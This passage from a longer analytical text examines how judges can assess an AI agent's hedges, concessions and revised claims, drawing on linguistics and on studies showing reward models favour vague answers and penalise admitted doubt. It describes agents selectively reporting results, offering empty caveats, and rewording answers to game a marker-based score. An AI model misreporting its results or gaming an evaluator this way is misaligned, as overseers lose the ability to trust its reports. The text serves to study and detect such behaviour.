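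A judge in 1930 would have had good reason to be suspicious of a particle that carried exactly the missing energy and escaped every instrument, but would have been wrong to treat that suspicion as a refutation. Schindler gives two more examples of hypotheses that were ad hoc by his standard but right. Copernicus said the stars were much farther away than anyone thought, to explain why they did not seem to shift as the Earth moved. Max Planck assumed that energy comes in separate packets because the assumption fitted the measured radiation from hot objects. Schindler concludes that scientists should avoid ad hoc hypotheses when they have a better option, but may use one when they don't.

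Verdicts on whole research programmes can also change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Urbach wrote a paper, with Lakatos's encouragement, arguing that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large gains in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead.

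### Comparing a claim before and after an objection

When an AI grants a point and restates its claim, a judge can compare the old and new versions by which cases they cover (scope), how sure the AI is of each (confidence), and what the new version predicts that the old one did not (new commitments).

Suppose an agent has tested training methods A and B on small, medium and large models. It reports that it is 90% sure B is better at all three sizes. A reviewer objects that the agent tried 50 settings for B but only 5 for A. Here is one possible reply:

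"You are right about the medium and large models. On the small model, I tried 50 settings for each method and B still led by 2 points, so I stand by that result. I am now about 70% sure that B is better on the larger models. If A gets 50 settings on the medium model, I expect B to lead by at least 1 point. If it doesn't, I will withdraw the recommendation."

Here is another:

"That is a good point, and tuning certainly matters. B is still clearly the better method when it is used properly."

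| | Original claim | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All three sizes | Firm for small models, tentative for larger ones | Wherever B is "used properly" |
| Confidence | 90% | About 70% for larger models | Unchanged |
| New commitment | – | B leads by at least 1 point on the medium model after equal tuning | None |

The first reply passes. The agent withdraws its claim only where the tuning was unequal, so the change answers the objection. If it had instead limited the claim to "models trained on English", the change would have been unrelated to tuning. Its new prediction is also about tuning. A prediction that B will use less memory would be as irrelevant as the acceleration of falling objects was to Zeus.

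The second reply fails, although it is polite and begins with a concession. "Used properly" lets the agent explain away any future loss, as "better for the right use case" did in the previous section, and nothing in the reply would help anyone find out whether B is better.

A rough calculation shows why the agent's confidence should fall. Suppose that, before the experiment, B had a 50% chance of being the better method for larger models. Suppose too that a lead as big as the one observed would appear 80% of the time if B were better and, if both methods were tuned equally well, 10% of the time if it were not. The odds that B is better would then be 80 to 10, a probability of 89%. Poor tuning of A makes such a lead more likely even if B is no better, so the lead is weaker evidence for B. If poor tuning raises the 10% to 40%, the odds fall to 80 to 40, a probability of 67%.

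The judge must compare the agent's confidence in the same claim before and after the objection. An agent that narrows its claim from all three model sizes to the small model alone may reasonably remain 90% sure, because the narrower claim is more likely to be true. If an objection is mistaken, the agent should say why and change nothing. A judge who rewarded every retreat would encourage *capitulation*, which is giving up a position under pressure, whether or not the objection was sound.

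### When the judge doesn't know the original claim

The comparison works only if the judge knows what the speaker claimed before the objection. If the agent first wrote only that "B looks promising", it can answer the reviewer by saying that it never meant the large models, and the judge cannot tell whether this is a clarification or a retreat. A speaker can also switch between a modest and a bold meaning of the same words, a problem that a later section discusses in the context of debate.

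An agent may also revise its claim before anyone else sees it. It could expect B to win everywhere, find that B loses on two benchmarks, and write a report that claims a win only on the other eight. The report would contain no sign of the change. To guard against this, a judge can have the agent record, before it runs the experiment, its claim, the cases the claim covers, its confidence and the results that would change its mind.

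Without such a record, the judge can still assess the final claim on its evidence. Votsis's two scientists reached the same theory by different routes, but their routes made no difference to whether it was true. Likewise, if B wins on eight benchmarks after fair tuning, that result holds even if the agent once expected B to win on ten. But if the judge knows that the agent chose those eight after seeing the results, the judge has reason to ask for a test on new benchmarks.

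## What do hedges and concessions do in language, and can empty ones be recognised by their wording?

Linguists have studied hedges since the early 1970s, and their findings give several reasons to doubt that wording alone can show whether a caveat is empty. A reliable test based on wording would be useful, because a careful reader could apply it without a record of the AI's earlier claims or any means of repeating its experiments, and a program could apply it to thousands of answers a day.

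### Degrees of truth

Linguists usually trace the term "hedge" to George Lakoff, who argued in *Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973) that many ordinary sentences are true only to a degree. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had asked people to rank animals by how closely each matched the ideal of a bird. Robins came first, followed by eagles, then chickens and ducks, then penguins, with bats far behind. Lakoff inferred that "A penguin is a bird" is less true than "A robin is a bird".

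Lakoff used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. By his rough estimate, an American man who is 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm) is tall to degree 0.55 but very tall only to degree 0.2. Lakoff counted "very" as a hedge because he used the term for all words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Many later linguists use it only for words that weaken a statement.

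Some of these words do more than weaken a claim. "Sort of" makes a partly true statement truer but a fully true one false. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is close to true, while "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is clearly a bird. Likewise, an agent that calls method B "sort of an improvement" has denied that B is a clear improvement.

Lakoff's account of "technically" is the most useful to a judge. He separated the criteria that define a category from other important criteria that its members normally meet. Let D be the degree to which something meets the definition, and P the degree to which it meets the other important criteria. As a first approximation, he proposed

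"technically an F" = min(D, 1 − P)

"strictly speaking, an F" = min(D, P)

His example was Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker by definition but did not hold typical Quaker views. If D is 1 and P is 0.2, "Nixon is technically a Quaker" is true to degree 0.8, and "Strictly speaking, Nixon is a Quaker" only to degree 0.2. So an agent that writes "B is technically an improvement" admits that B lacks something people expect of an improvement, but does not tell the judge what is missing.

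### Approximators and shields

Lakoff's hedges change what a sentence claims. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) studied how physicians in a large paediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another, and found that they also used another kind of hedge. *Hedged testimony*, a philosophical paper, says the physicians hedged about once every fifteen seconds.

Prince and colleagues described two kinds of hedge. An *approximator* changes what the doctor reports, as "sort of" does in "His feet were sort of blue". A *shield*, such as "I think" in "I think his feet were blue", leaves the reported colour unchanged but shows that the doctor is less committed to the claim.

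A judge has to check "roughly" and "I think" differently, as with doubt about the world and doubt in the speaker. If B leads by 12 points, "B leads by roughly 4 points" is wrong, but "I think B leads by 4 points" may still be a true report of the agent's opinion.

Some shields report another person's opinion. In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher Peter van Elswyk imagines someone asking which plant wilted and hearing "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted." The listener cannot tell from this hedged answer what the speaker believes. Similarly, when an agent says "Some researchers consider B unreliable," the judge cannot tell whether the agent agrees with those researchers, disagrees with them or has no view.

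The division between approximators and shields is hard to apply. *Hedging*, the introduction to a volume on the subject from Viadrina, a German university, repeats the linguist John Skelton's objection that the division "seems to be sustainable only in the abstract". An agent might write "roughly 4 points" because B's lead varied between 3 and 5 points from run to run, or because it never looked up the exact figure. A reader can't tell from the wording whether "roughly" describes the results or covers for the agent's ignorance.

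### Why writers hedge

The linguist Ken Hyland, who studied biology articles in the 1990s, sorted hedges by their purpose. Some make a statement more accurate, as when a biologist writes that a protein is "partly" responsible for an effect or that the data "suggest" it. Others protect the writer if the claim turns out to be false. With a third group, such as "one possible explanation is", the writer treats other scientists as entitled to disagree. A single hedge can serve all three purposes. Salager-Meyer's *I Think That Perhaps You Should* describes similar views of hedges, as accurate reports of certainty, ways to reduce the threat to the writer, or politeness between writers and editors.

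Only the first purpose guarantees a connection between the hedge and the evidence. Someone who hedges for self-protection may be worried about a real weakness or may just be cautious by temperament. Hedging out of politeness has even less to do with the evidence. According to Viadrina, Greg Myers argued that scientists hedge a new claim to show that it is provisional until their colleagues accept it, so the hedge reflects the writer's relation to the readers rather than how probable the claim is. He suggested that an unhedged sentence in a research article is probably not a statement of new knowledge.

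Hedging customs also differ between countries. Michael Clyne found that German scholars hedge more than native English speakers, even when they write in English. In another comparison, Finnish students hedged more than American ones. The German and Finnish writers may simply have learned different customs, so a reader who measured doubt by counting hedges could wrongly conclude that they were less sure of their facts.

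Counting hedges also doesn't show whether they are in the right places. One study that Viadrina describes found that the literary critic F. R. Leavis, in *The Great Tradition*, hedged statements that few people would dispute and left controversial ones unhedged. This drew attention to minor questions, while his large claims about English literature passed without discussion. An AI report could do the same by hedging about the font size in a chart and then stating flatly that one method is better than another.

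### Why readers assume there is a reason

Readers usually assume that a writer who hedges has a reason. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) sets out maxims that people expect one another to follow in conversation, and uses them to explain how people communicate more than their words literally mean. The maxim of *quantity*, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, is to give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more. The maxim of *quality* is to try to say only what is true, which rules out claims the speaker lacks evidence for. The two can conflict when a speaker knows less than the listener wants to know.

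Suppose a customer asks an agent whether B is better than A for large models, and it replies, "B may be better." A plain "yes" or "no" would have been more useful, so a customer who assumes the agent is trying to be helpful will probably infer that it lacks the evidence to give one. The agent has implied this without stating it, and it could still cancel the implication. In Grice's example, someone who says only that they seem to see something red can add that there is no reason to doubt that it is red.

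An empty caveat misleads in the same way. A reader who sees "Results may vary" at the end of a report will assume the agent had a reason to write it, and so must have noticed some variation worth mentioning. But if the agent ends every report this way, it added the sentence by default, and the reader has credited it with care it did not take.

Van Elswyk thinks the maxim of quantity is the wrong explanation because it concerns how much a speaker claims, not how firmly. Someone who knows that the monstera wilted but says "The monstera or the snake plant wilted" has claimed too little, whereas someone who says "The monstera might have wilted" has named the same plant as a confident speaker would, but with less force. He also denies that hedging is uncooperative, since "I don't know, but the monstera might have wilted" is more helpful than "I don't know."

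He proposes instead that a plain statement signals that the speaker knows it is true, and that a hedge suspends this signal. Two tests support this proposal. It sounds contradictory to say "I don't know. But the monstera wilted", but "I don't know. But I think the monstera wilted" sounds fine. And "How do you know?" is a natural reply to "The monstera wilted" but an odd one to "The monstera wilted, I think", because the speaker who hedged never implied knowing that it wilted.

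The second test suggests a problem for the judge. When an agent says "B is better, I think", the question that would normally bring out the evidence no longer fits, so a judge who wants the evidence has to ask what makes the agent think so. Whichever explanation is right, the reader is inferring what evidence the speaker has from the speaker's choice of words, and that inference is only as reliable as the speaker's habits in using those words.

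### Granting a point and granting it only to rebut it

Concessions have a more definite structure than hedges. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) surveys how linguists define them. In an *indirect* concession, two statements support opposite conclusions, as in "This dress is gorgeous, but it is expensive." The beauty is a reason to buy the dress and the price is a reason not to. A *direct* concession states the unexpected outcome and leaves the listener to guess the reason, as in "This dress is gorgeous, but I am not buying it."

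In an indirect concession, the second half normally determines which conclusion the sentence supports. "The dress is expensive, but it is gorgeous" leans towards buying it. Likewise, "A was badly tuned, but B won by 4 points" supports B, while "B won by 4 points, but A was badly tuned" casts doubt on B. A judge who only checks whether the report mentions the tuning problem will treat the two sentences as equal.

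Many concessions are not part of an argument. "Although it is December, there is no snow" expresses surprise about a fact that anyone can see. Musi and colleagues count a concession as *argumentative* only if the speaker asserts the statement that overrides the conceded point and that statement is open to dispute. "He states that, despite the difficult situation, the company will not go bankrupt" fails the first condition, because the person reporting the prediction may not believe it.

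The conceded point can come from a real opponent or an imagined one. With a real opponent, one person makes a point, and the other accepts it as valid and then makes a claim that may conflict with it. With an imagined opponent, the speaker also supplies the opponent's point before anyone has raised it, as in "Sure, one could object that B needs more memory." An agent that writes a report alone can only concede to imagined opponents, so it can grant a weak objection and leave out the strong one.

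Theorists of rhetoric have long known that conceding a point can be a good tactic. Musi and colleagues quote Chaim Perelman's remark that by giving up certain arguments "a speaker can strengthen his position" and display fairness. The next section considers whether this works on judges. Studies of conversation have found that concessions do two different jobs. Elizabeth Couper-Kuhlen and Sandra Thompson describe speakers who concede to back down from an overstatement, while Charles Antaki and Margaret Wetherell describe speakers who do so to undermine the other side's arguments and strengthen their own position.

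Take again the reviewer's objection that the agent tried 50 settings for B and only 5 for A. The agent could answer in any of these ways:

- "You are right, so I withdraw the claim that B is better."
- "You are right, but I have since tried 45 more settings for A, and its score rose by only 0.1 points."
- "You are right that tuning matters, but B is clearly the better method."

In the first reply, the agent grants the point and gives up the claim. In the second, it grants the point in order to rebut it, which is legitimate because it explains why the point does not change the result. The third is worded like a rebuttal but gives no reason, so the concession is inconsequential. The second and third replies open with the same words and both use "but", so to tell them apart a judge has to read what follows "but" and decide whether it answers the objection.

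### Finding hedges and concessions automatically

Programs that look for hedges are older than today's language models. In 2010 CoNLL, an annual conference on language processing, ran a contest, or "shared task", in which research teams built programs to find sentences containing uncertain information in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. For the biology papers, the programs also had to mark the part of the sentence that each hedge applied to, called its *scope*. In "B may help small models, and it uses less memory", the scope of "may" ends at the comma. The programs did better on the biology papers, where authors hedge in fairly regular ways, than on Wikipedia. They only had to find where a text expressed uncertainty, not judge whether the writer was uncertain or had any reason to be.

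Even finding hedges is hard, because the same word can hedge in one place and not in another. "May" gives permission in "Users may download the code." Musi and colleagues point out that "I think" weakens a claim at the end of a sentence ("It is not worth buying, I think") but may only mark an opinion at the start. Viadrina concludes that no word is inherently a hedge, so a definitive list is impossible. Steven Darian even counted "one" as a hedge in "one solution is".

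Van Elswyk shows that whether a word hedges can depend on a sentence that someone else uttered. "The monstera might have wilted" is a hedged answer to "Which plant wilted?" but a direct answer to "Might the monstera have wilted?" A word can even do both at once. Suppose the reply to "Which plant wilted?" is "A plant in the living room must have wilted. Therefore it is possible that the monstera wilted." The last sentence is hedged as an answer to the question, but not as a conclusion from the sentence before it, which implies only that the monstera possibly wilted. A program that labels each word as a hedge or a non-hedge has no correct label for "possible" here.

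Concessions are at least as difficult to recognise by their wording. Musi and colleagues collected comments from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people try to change one another's opinions. They concentrated on "but", "though", "however" and "while", which made up 85% of the words that might introduce a concession. An expert went through 980 passages containing one of these words and found an argumentative concession, which accepts a point another user has made, in only 229 (23%).

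Non-experts disagreed about which passages qualified when five paid workers labelled each of 2,440 further passages. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 on one half of the passages and 0.22 on the other. One sentence that misled them said roughly that the war was not worth the suffering, but that it is disingenuous to say nothing good came of it. This looks like partial agreement, but the expert read it as an attack on the other person's view, with the first half only limiting the attack.

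The researchers then trained a program on the expert's labels. In new passages it found 58% of the concessions, and only 38% of the passages it picked out contained one. They also tried a list of 116 patterns, such as "I fully agree that". About half the passages the list picked out (48%) contained a concession, but it found only a quarter of all the concessions. The program used methods from before large language models, so its score is weak evidence of what a current model could do. The disagreement among the human readers is harder to dismiss, because better software cannot match a standard that people do not share.

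### Bakhshi's count of performed doubt

In April 2026, Bakhshi tried to distinguish real expressions of doubt from imitations by their wording. The study compared 225 argumentative texts in three groups of 75. Experts wrote the first group for outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and non-experts wrote the second, mostly for blogs and online magazines. Both groups date from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so AI is unlikely to have helped write them. Four language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google, produced the third group in answer to questions on the experts' topics.

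Bakhshi calls a marker *genuine* if it ties a claim to evidence or gives it a definite strength. Genuine markers include verbs such as "may" and "must", adverbs such as "probably", phrases such as "judging by the biopsy results", and statements of where the evidence came from, such as "we measured". A *performed* marker sounds thoughtful but gives no source or condition for the doubt. Some appeal to complexity, as in "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers". Others refer to a viewpoint without naming it, as in "from a certain perspective".

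Two formulas combine the counts. Let *g* be the number of genuine markers per sentence, *p* the number of performed markers per sentence, and *r* the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, such as rhetorical questions and groups of three parallel phrases. Then

genuine-to-performed ratio = *g* / (*p* + 1)

form-meaning divergence = *r* × *p* / (*g* + 1)

The divergence is meant to be high when a text is both ornate and full of performed doubt. Because the formula multiplies *r* by *p*, a text with no markers of performed doubt scores zero, however ornate it is.

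The table gives the averages for each group. The row marked "direct division" shows the average number of genuine markers divided by the average number of performed ones, a figure that is not in the study.

| | Experts | Non-experts | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Genuine-to-performed ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
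| Direct division | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Texts with an open ending | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The AI texts had about 11 performed markers per 100 sentences, compared with 6 in the experts' texts. Experts and non-experts used them at almost the same rate, so performed doubt is not simply a sign that the writer lacks expertise. The models also used more genuine markers than the non-experts and nearly as many as the experts.

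Eighteen of the AI texts had open endings, which leave the question unresolved, compared with 6 texts by non-experts and 2 by experts. Bakhshi suggests that models may have learned to finish with stock phrases such as "remains an open question", whether or not the evidence is undecided.

### Problems with the count

The genuine-to-performed ratio mostly measures how often genuine markers appear. According to Bakhshi, a value above 1 means that genuine markers outweigh performed ones, and a value below 1 means the reverse. But the experts used five genuine markers for every performed one and still scored only 0.267, because the formula adds 1 to the denominator to prevent division by zero. That 1 is so much larger than the number of performed markers per sentence that the ratio almost equals the number of genuine markers per sentence, and a text could pass 1 only with more than one genuine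 marker per sentence. The formula also ranks the AI texts above the non-experts' texts, while direct division puts the AI texts last. The separate counts of genuine and performed markers are therefore more informative than the ratio.

The divergence score has a milder version of the same fault. Its denominator is 1.283 for the experts' average and 1.242 for the AI average, a difference of about 3%, so the score hardly reflects how well a text grounds its claims. The gap between the groups comes almost entirely from the performed markers and the rhetorical devices.

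Counts also varied widely within each group. If they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI text would contain more performed markers than a randomly chosen expert text only about 70% of the time. So a judge could not conclude much from a high count in one answer.

A language model assigned the labels, and Bakhshi did not systematically check them against human readers' labels. The workers who read the ChangeMyView comments had trouble agreeing on what counts as a concession, and deciding whether a doubt is performed looks no easier. If the model tends to label "nuanced" as performed in one style of prose and as genuine in another, the labels could account for some of the gap between the groups.

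The comparison is further complicated by the prompt, which told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". The human writers had no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks the request for honesty probably reduced performed doubt, so AI text elsewhere would show even more of it. But the request could equally have increased it, since a model told to discuss uncertainty on a topic where it has nothing specific to doubt may fall back on stock phrases. The request may also explain some of the open endings. The study did not compare the same models with and without the instruction, which would settle this.

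A more basic problem is that the study did not measure whether the claims were true or the doubts justified. Its counts can at best identify wording without content, and can't be used to tell whether a caveat is informative. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that even the confidence behind a given phrase varies from task to task.

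Wording is also an unreliable guide to content. The empty caveat "Results may vary and further work is needed" contains "may", which is on the list of genuine markers, and nothing from the performed list. A judge can still use performed markers to decide where to look, by checking whether a condition follows each "it depends". But a score based on these markers would be easy to game. An agent could replace "The effect of tuning is deeply nuanced" with "The evidence suggests that the effect of tuning may be complicated", which swaps a performed marker for two genuine ones, "suggests" and "may", without telling the reader anything more about tuning.

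## Do judges reward empty caveats?

An agent has a reason to swap one empty phrase for another only if judges reward the new one. For decades, psychologists have tested how people respond to a speaker who mentions the other side's case. More recently, machine-learning researchers have measured how automated judges score vague answers and admissions of doubt.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

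A *one-sided* message gives only the case for its conclusion, while a *two-sided* message also raises objections to it. A two-sided message is *refutational* if it answers those objections and *nonrefutational* if it doesn't.

Suppose a city council sends out leaflets in favour of a tram line. A one-sided leaflet promises shorter journeys and cleaner air. A nonrefutational leaflet adds that the building work will close the high street for a year. A refutational leaflet mentions the closure too, then explains how the council will compensate the shops.

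In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, that compared these kinds of message. According to a popular article, *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, it covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants. The table shows how two-sided messages did against one-sided ones.

| Two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Not advertising, objection answered | Higher | Higher |
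| Not advertising, objection unanswered | No significant difference | Lower |
| Advertising, objection answered (few studies) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Advertising, objection unanswered | Higher | No significant difference |

Outside advertising, raising an objection helped speakers who answered it and hurt speakers who didn't. O'Keefe found that this effect depended little on the audience's education or on whether it already agreed with the speaker, although other writers had often suggested otherwise.

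Any single message may have quirks that affect the result, so it helps to repeat such a comparison with many messages. *Testing a model of message sidedness* describes an experiment with 17 messages. Refutational messages were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational ones. Sally Jackson and Mike Allen had found the same order in an earlier meta-analysis.

Suppose readers treat an AI's report in the same way, and an agent knows that it tuned method A badly but has no time to repeat the experiment. If it admits this and has no answer to it, it will probably persuade fewer readers than if it had kept quiet. Another agent could raise a weak objection, such as B's slightly higher memory use, answer it easily, and both seem more credible and persuade more readers. Its concession may be true and its answer sound, but the reader learns nothing from them about the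 tuning.

The results for advertising suggest a different use for a concession. Admitting a fault without answering it made advertisements more credible and not significantly less persuasive. This may be because advertisers choose which fault to admit. A café that admits its chairs are ugly will lose few customers, and some readers may be more willing to believe what it says about its coffee, even though the admission is no evidence about the coffee.

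It is also unclear whether conceding a point before rebutting it works better than rebutting it alone. Musi and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Christopher Wolfe, Anne Britt and Jodie Butler in which students rated written arguments. The students agreed more with texts that presented and rebutted opposing arguments, and rated both the texts and their authors more highly. Adding a concession before the rebuttal did not make an argument seem better. But the students were reading alone, and the politeness of a concession may matter more when two people argue face to face.

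All these effects are probably small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of choices persuaders face, including whether to write a one-sided or two-sided message. For a typical choice, the average correlation with persuasiveness was about 0.10. If half of all readers were persuaded overall, a correlation of that size would mean the better version persuaded 55% of its readers and the worse one 45%.

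O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated 95% prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect would fall in a new setting. These intervals included both positive and negative values, so the version that works better on average may work worse for a particular message. The intervals still included both when the conditions were specified more closely. A judge therefore can't assume that a concession has persuaded a reader, or that an agent will lose the argument because of an admission.

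### Concessions in online arguments

Most of this research used messages that experimenters had prepared. Musi and colleagues instead examined real arguments from the ChangeMyView forum, where users award a point called a delta to a commenter who changes their mind. The delta gives researchers a direct sign that an argument worked. The dataset pairs each winning comment with a losing reply to the same post, chosen to be as similar in topic as possible.

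Human readers found fewer concessions to another user's point in winning comments (262) than in losing ones (314). If concessions persuaded people, winning comments should have contained more. But losing comments also contained more of the four words the researchers used to find concessions (7,503 against 5,536), so their higher count of concessions is not good evidence that concessions do harm. Concessions were significantly rarer in winning comments in one of the three samples, and the other two showed no significant difference.

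Musi and colleagues suggest that the forum's rules explain why concessions did not help. Users must be polite and must not accuse one another of being unwilling to change their minds, so everyone is expected to be charitable. Readers may therefore have learned to ignore "You're right that..." as routine, since a concession that every commenter makes gives them no information about the commenter.

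A commenter with a weak case may concede more often because the other side has more good points, which could hide any benefit from conceding. The count did not separate concessions followed by a good answer from those followed by a bare "but", although the experiments on two-sided messages suggest this difference matters.

Comments on Yahoo News showed a different pattern. A program that Musi and colleagues had trained found concessions in 49% of comments labelled persuasive (321 of 649) and 33% of those labelled unpersuasive (417 of 1,263). But the labels came from outsiders, who marked whether a comment contained persuasive language or seemed intended to persuade. Nobody recorded whether the comments changed readers' minds, so the result is no evidence that concessions do. It is only weak evidence that concessions look persuasive, because the program made many mistakes on ChangeMyView.

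Hedges have mixed effects too. Musi and colleagues cite research by Ken Hyland in which hedges seemed to make scientific writing more persuasive. They also cite a study by Kevin Blankenship and Thomas Holtgraves in which hedges made other kinds of message less persuasive. A scientist may read "the data suggest" as a sign of competence, but a shopper who hears "I think" may conclude that the seller doesn't know the product.

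### Reward models and vague answers

Even a small preference in a reward model can become a habit in the models trained on it, but such a preference is hard to measure from ordinary answers. A vague answer may also be longer, friendlier or less accurate than a specific one, so a difference in score could have several causes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate vagueness by having a language model rewrite the same answer in two ways:

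1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer as a broad overview that touches on many aspects of the subject without giving details. This is the vague version.
3. It rewrites the vague version to be precise, going deeper into the most relevant aspect and keeping roughly the same length. This is the specific version.
4. A reward model scores both versions, and people choose the one they prefer.

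The third step is useful because rewriting can change an answer in unrequested ways, such as by polishing its grammar. If the researchers had used the original answer as the specific version and compared it with a rewrite, the reward model might have responded to the better grammar. Here both versions are rewrites, so such changes should mostly cancel out.

The researchers used 100 questions about language-processing research, 78 of them written by people and 22 generated. They reported two measures. The *skew* is the share of pairs in which the model gives the vague version the higher score. The *miscalibration rate* is the share in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority:

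miscalibration rate = (pairs where the model and the human majority disagree) / (all pairs)

"Miscalibration" here means disagreement with people, and has nothing to do with whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

On average, four reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, and their choices differed from the human majority's in more than half. Although they were trained to predict human preferences, they did no better than chance on these pairs. For list formatting, their choices differed from people's in only about 15% of pairs. Three general-purpose language models that the researchers asked to pick the better answer also departed from human preferences on vagueness.

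In one pair, the question was about research on generating clarification questions, which a chatbot asks when a request is unclear. The specific answer named types of model and described how researchers train them on ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer called the subject "a multifaceted research area" and had eight headings, such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", with little under each. People preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

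Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalise vague statements less in the data used to train reward models because such statements are harder to falsify. This would be an example of Popper's trade-off between a claim's safety from refutation and its content. An annotator can more easily mark a specific claim as wrong than a sentence that rules out almost nothing. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

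The experiment has some weaknesses. The vague answer in the example is arranged under headings, while the specific one is prose. In a separate test, the reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, so they may have been responding partly to layout. The vague versions also mention more topics, so the models may have been responding partly to breadth rather than to vagueness itself.

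The human comparison was also small. Because the questions needed expert knowledge, three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, and they knew what the study was about. They mostly agreed with one another, but they may have been more alert to vagueness than ordinary readers. With only 100 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true rate of disagreement could be above or below half, although it is clearly far higher than the rate for formatting.

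### The penalty for "I'm not entirely sure"

If reward models favour vague answers, they might be expected to favour hedged ones too. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the opposite. They gave five reward models questions with one correct answer, from four sets that included school mathematics and general knowledge. They worded each answer in two ways:

- "The answer is [X]."
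- "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is [X]."

With correct and incorrect answers, this makes four combinations. In the researchers' view, a reward model that is good at the task should rank them as follows, from best to worst:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

A hedge should slightly lower the score of a correct answer, because it makes the answer less useful, and raise the score of a wrong answer, because it warns the reader. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer. The last column shows how much hedging a correct answer reduced the rate at which the model chose it over a wrong one, in percentage points averaged over the four sets.

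| Reward model | School mathematics | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |

In 19 of the 20 cases, the reward model usually preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same wrong answer with one. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average.

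Skywork-Llama-8B topped a public ranking of reward models when the researchers tested it. Averaged over the four sets, it scored a correct answer that expressed doubt above a wrong answer stated directly only 46% of the time, and on school mathematics only 26.5% of the time.

People often say "I'm not entirely sure" when they are wrong, so a judge who doesn't know the correct answer can treat the phrase as evidence that an answer is wrong. This could partly justify choosing a direct answer over a different, hedged one. It can't justify preferring the direct version when both versions give the same wrong answer, because only the hedged version warns the reader.

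The experimenters also attached the phrase to right and wrong answers alike, so its likelihood ratio within the experiment was 1. An ideal judge who knew this would have ignored the phrase when judging whether an answer was right.

For most of the reward models tested, the penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers to an MMLU question correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had ranked them wrongly. AllenAI-Llama-8B did better on PlausibleQA, where the figure fell from 84.6% to 23.5%.

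In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then checked whether the model favoured higher confidence on the questions it could answer. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), the five models ranged from 0.001 to 0.35.

If hedging lowers a model's score both when it is right and when it is wrong, a model trained on such scores would learn to stop hedging. If the model had written "I am unsure" mostly when it was wrong, the judge would lose a useful signal.

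### Vagueness without doubt

The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed how much an answer says about its subject. Fein and colleagues kept the answer the same and changed how sure the speaker claimed to be. Here are invented examples of each combination:

| | No admitted doubt | Admitted doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "B beats A by 4 points after equal tuning." | "I'm not sure B beats A, because I tried only 5 settings for A." |
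| Vague | "B brings a range of benefits in accuracy, efficiency and robustness." | "I'm not sure, but B may have a range of benefits." |

In the vagueness experiment, the reward models tended to prefer vague answers to specific ones. In the uncertainty experiment, they preferred specific answers that admitted no doubt to specific answers that did. A model with both preferences will give a high score to the sentence about a range of benefits, which sounds confident but commits the agent to almost nothing. It will give a lower score to the admission about the 5 settings, although that is the most useful sentence in the table for a reader deciding between A and B.

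This combination is a prediction, since neither experiment tested both changes together. The experiments also used different questions and different reward models, although some of the models came from the same Skywork family. The difference in questions matters because an overview can look like a good answer to an open question about a research field, but it wouldn't answer a mathematics problem.

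The experiments also don't test the most common kind of empty caveat, such as "Results may vary and further work is needed." This is vague but expresses no doubt about anything in particular. A reward model might reward it as harmless breadth or penalize it as doubt. A language model that grades answers against a written guide could react differently, especially if the guide gives credit for stating limitations, as the one described in the first section does.

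Developers can change what a reward model prefers, and a later section covers some ways to do this, but the problem persists. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists confidence and length among the surface features that can earn an answer a higher reward without making it more correct.

### Repeating the limitations that authors disclose

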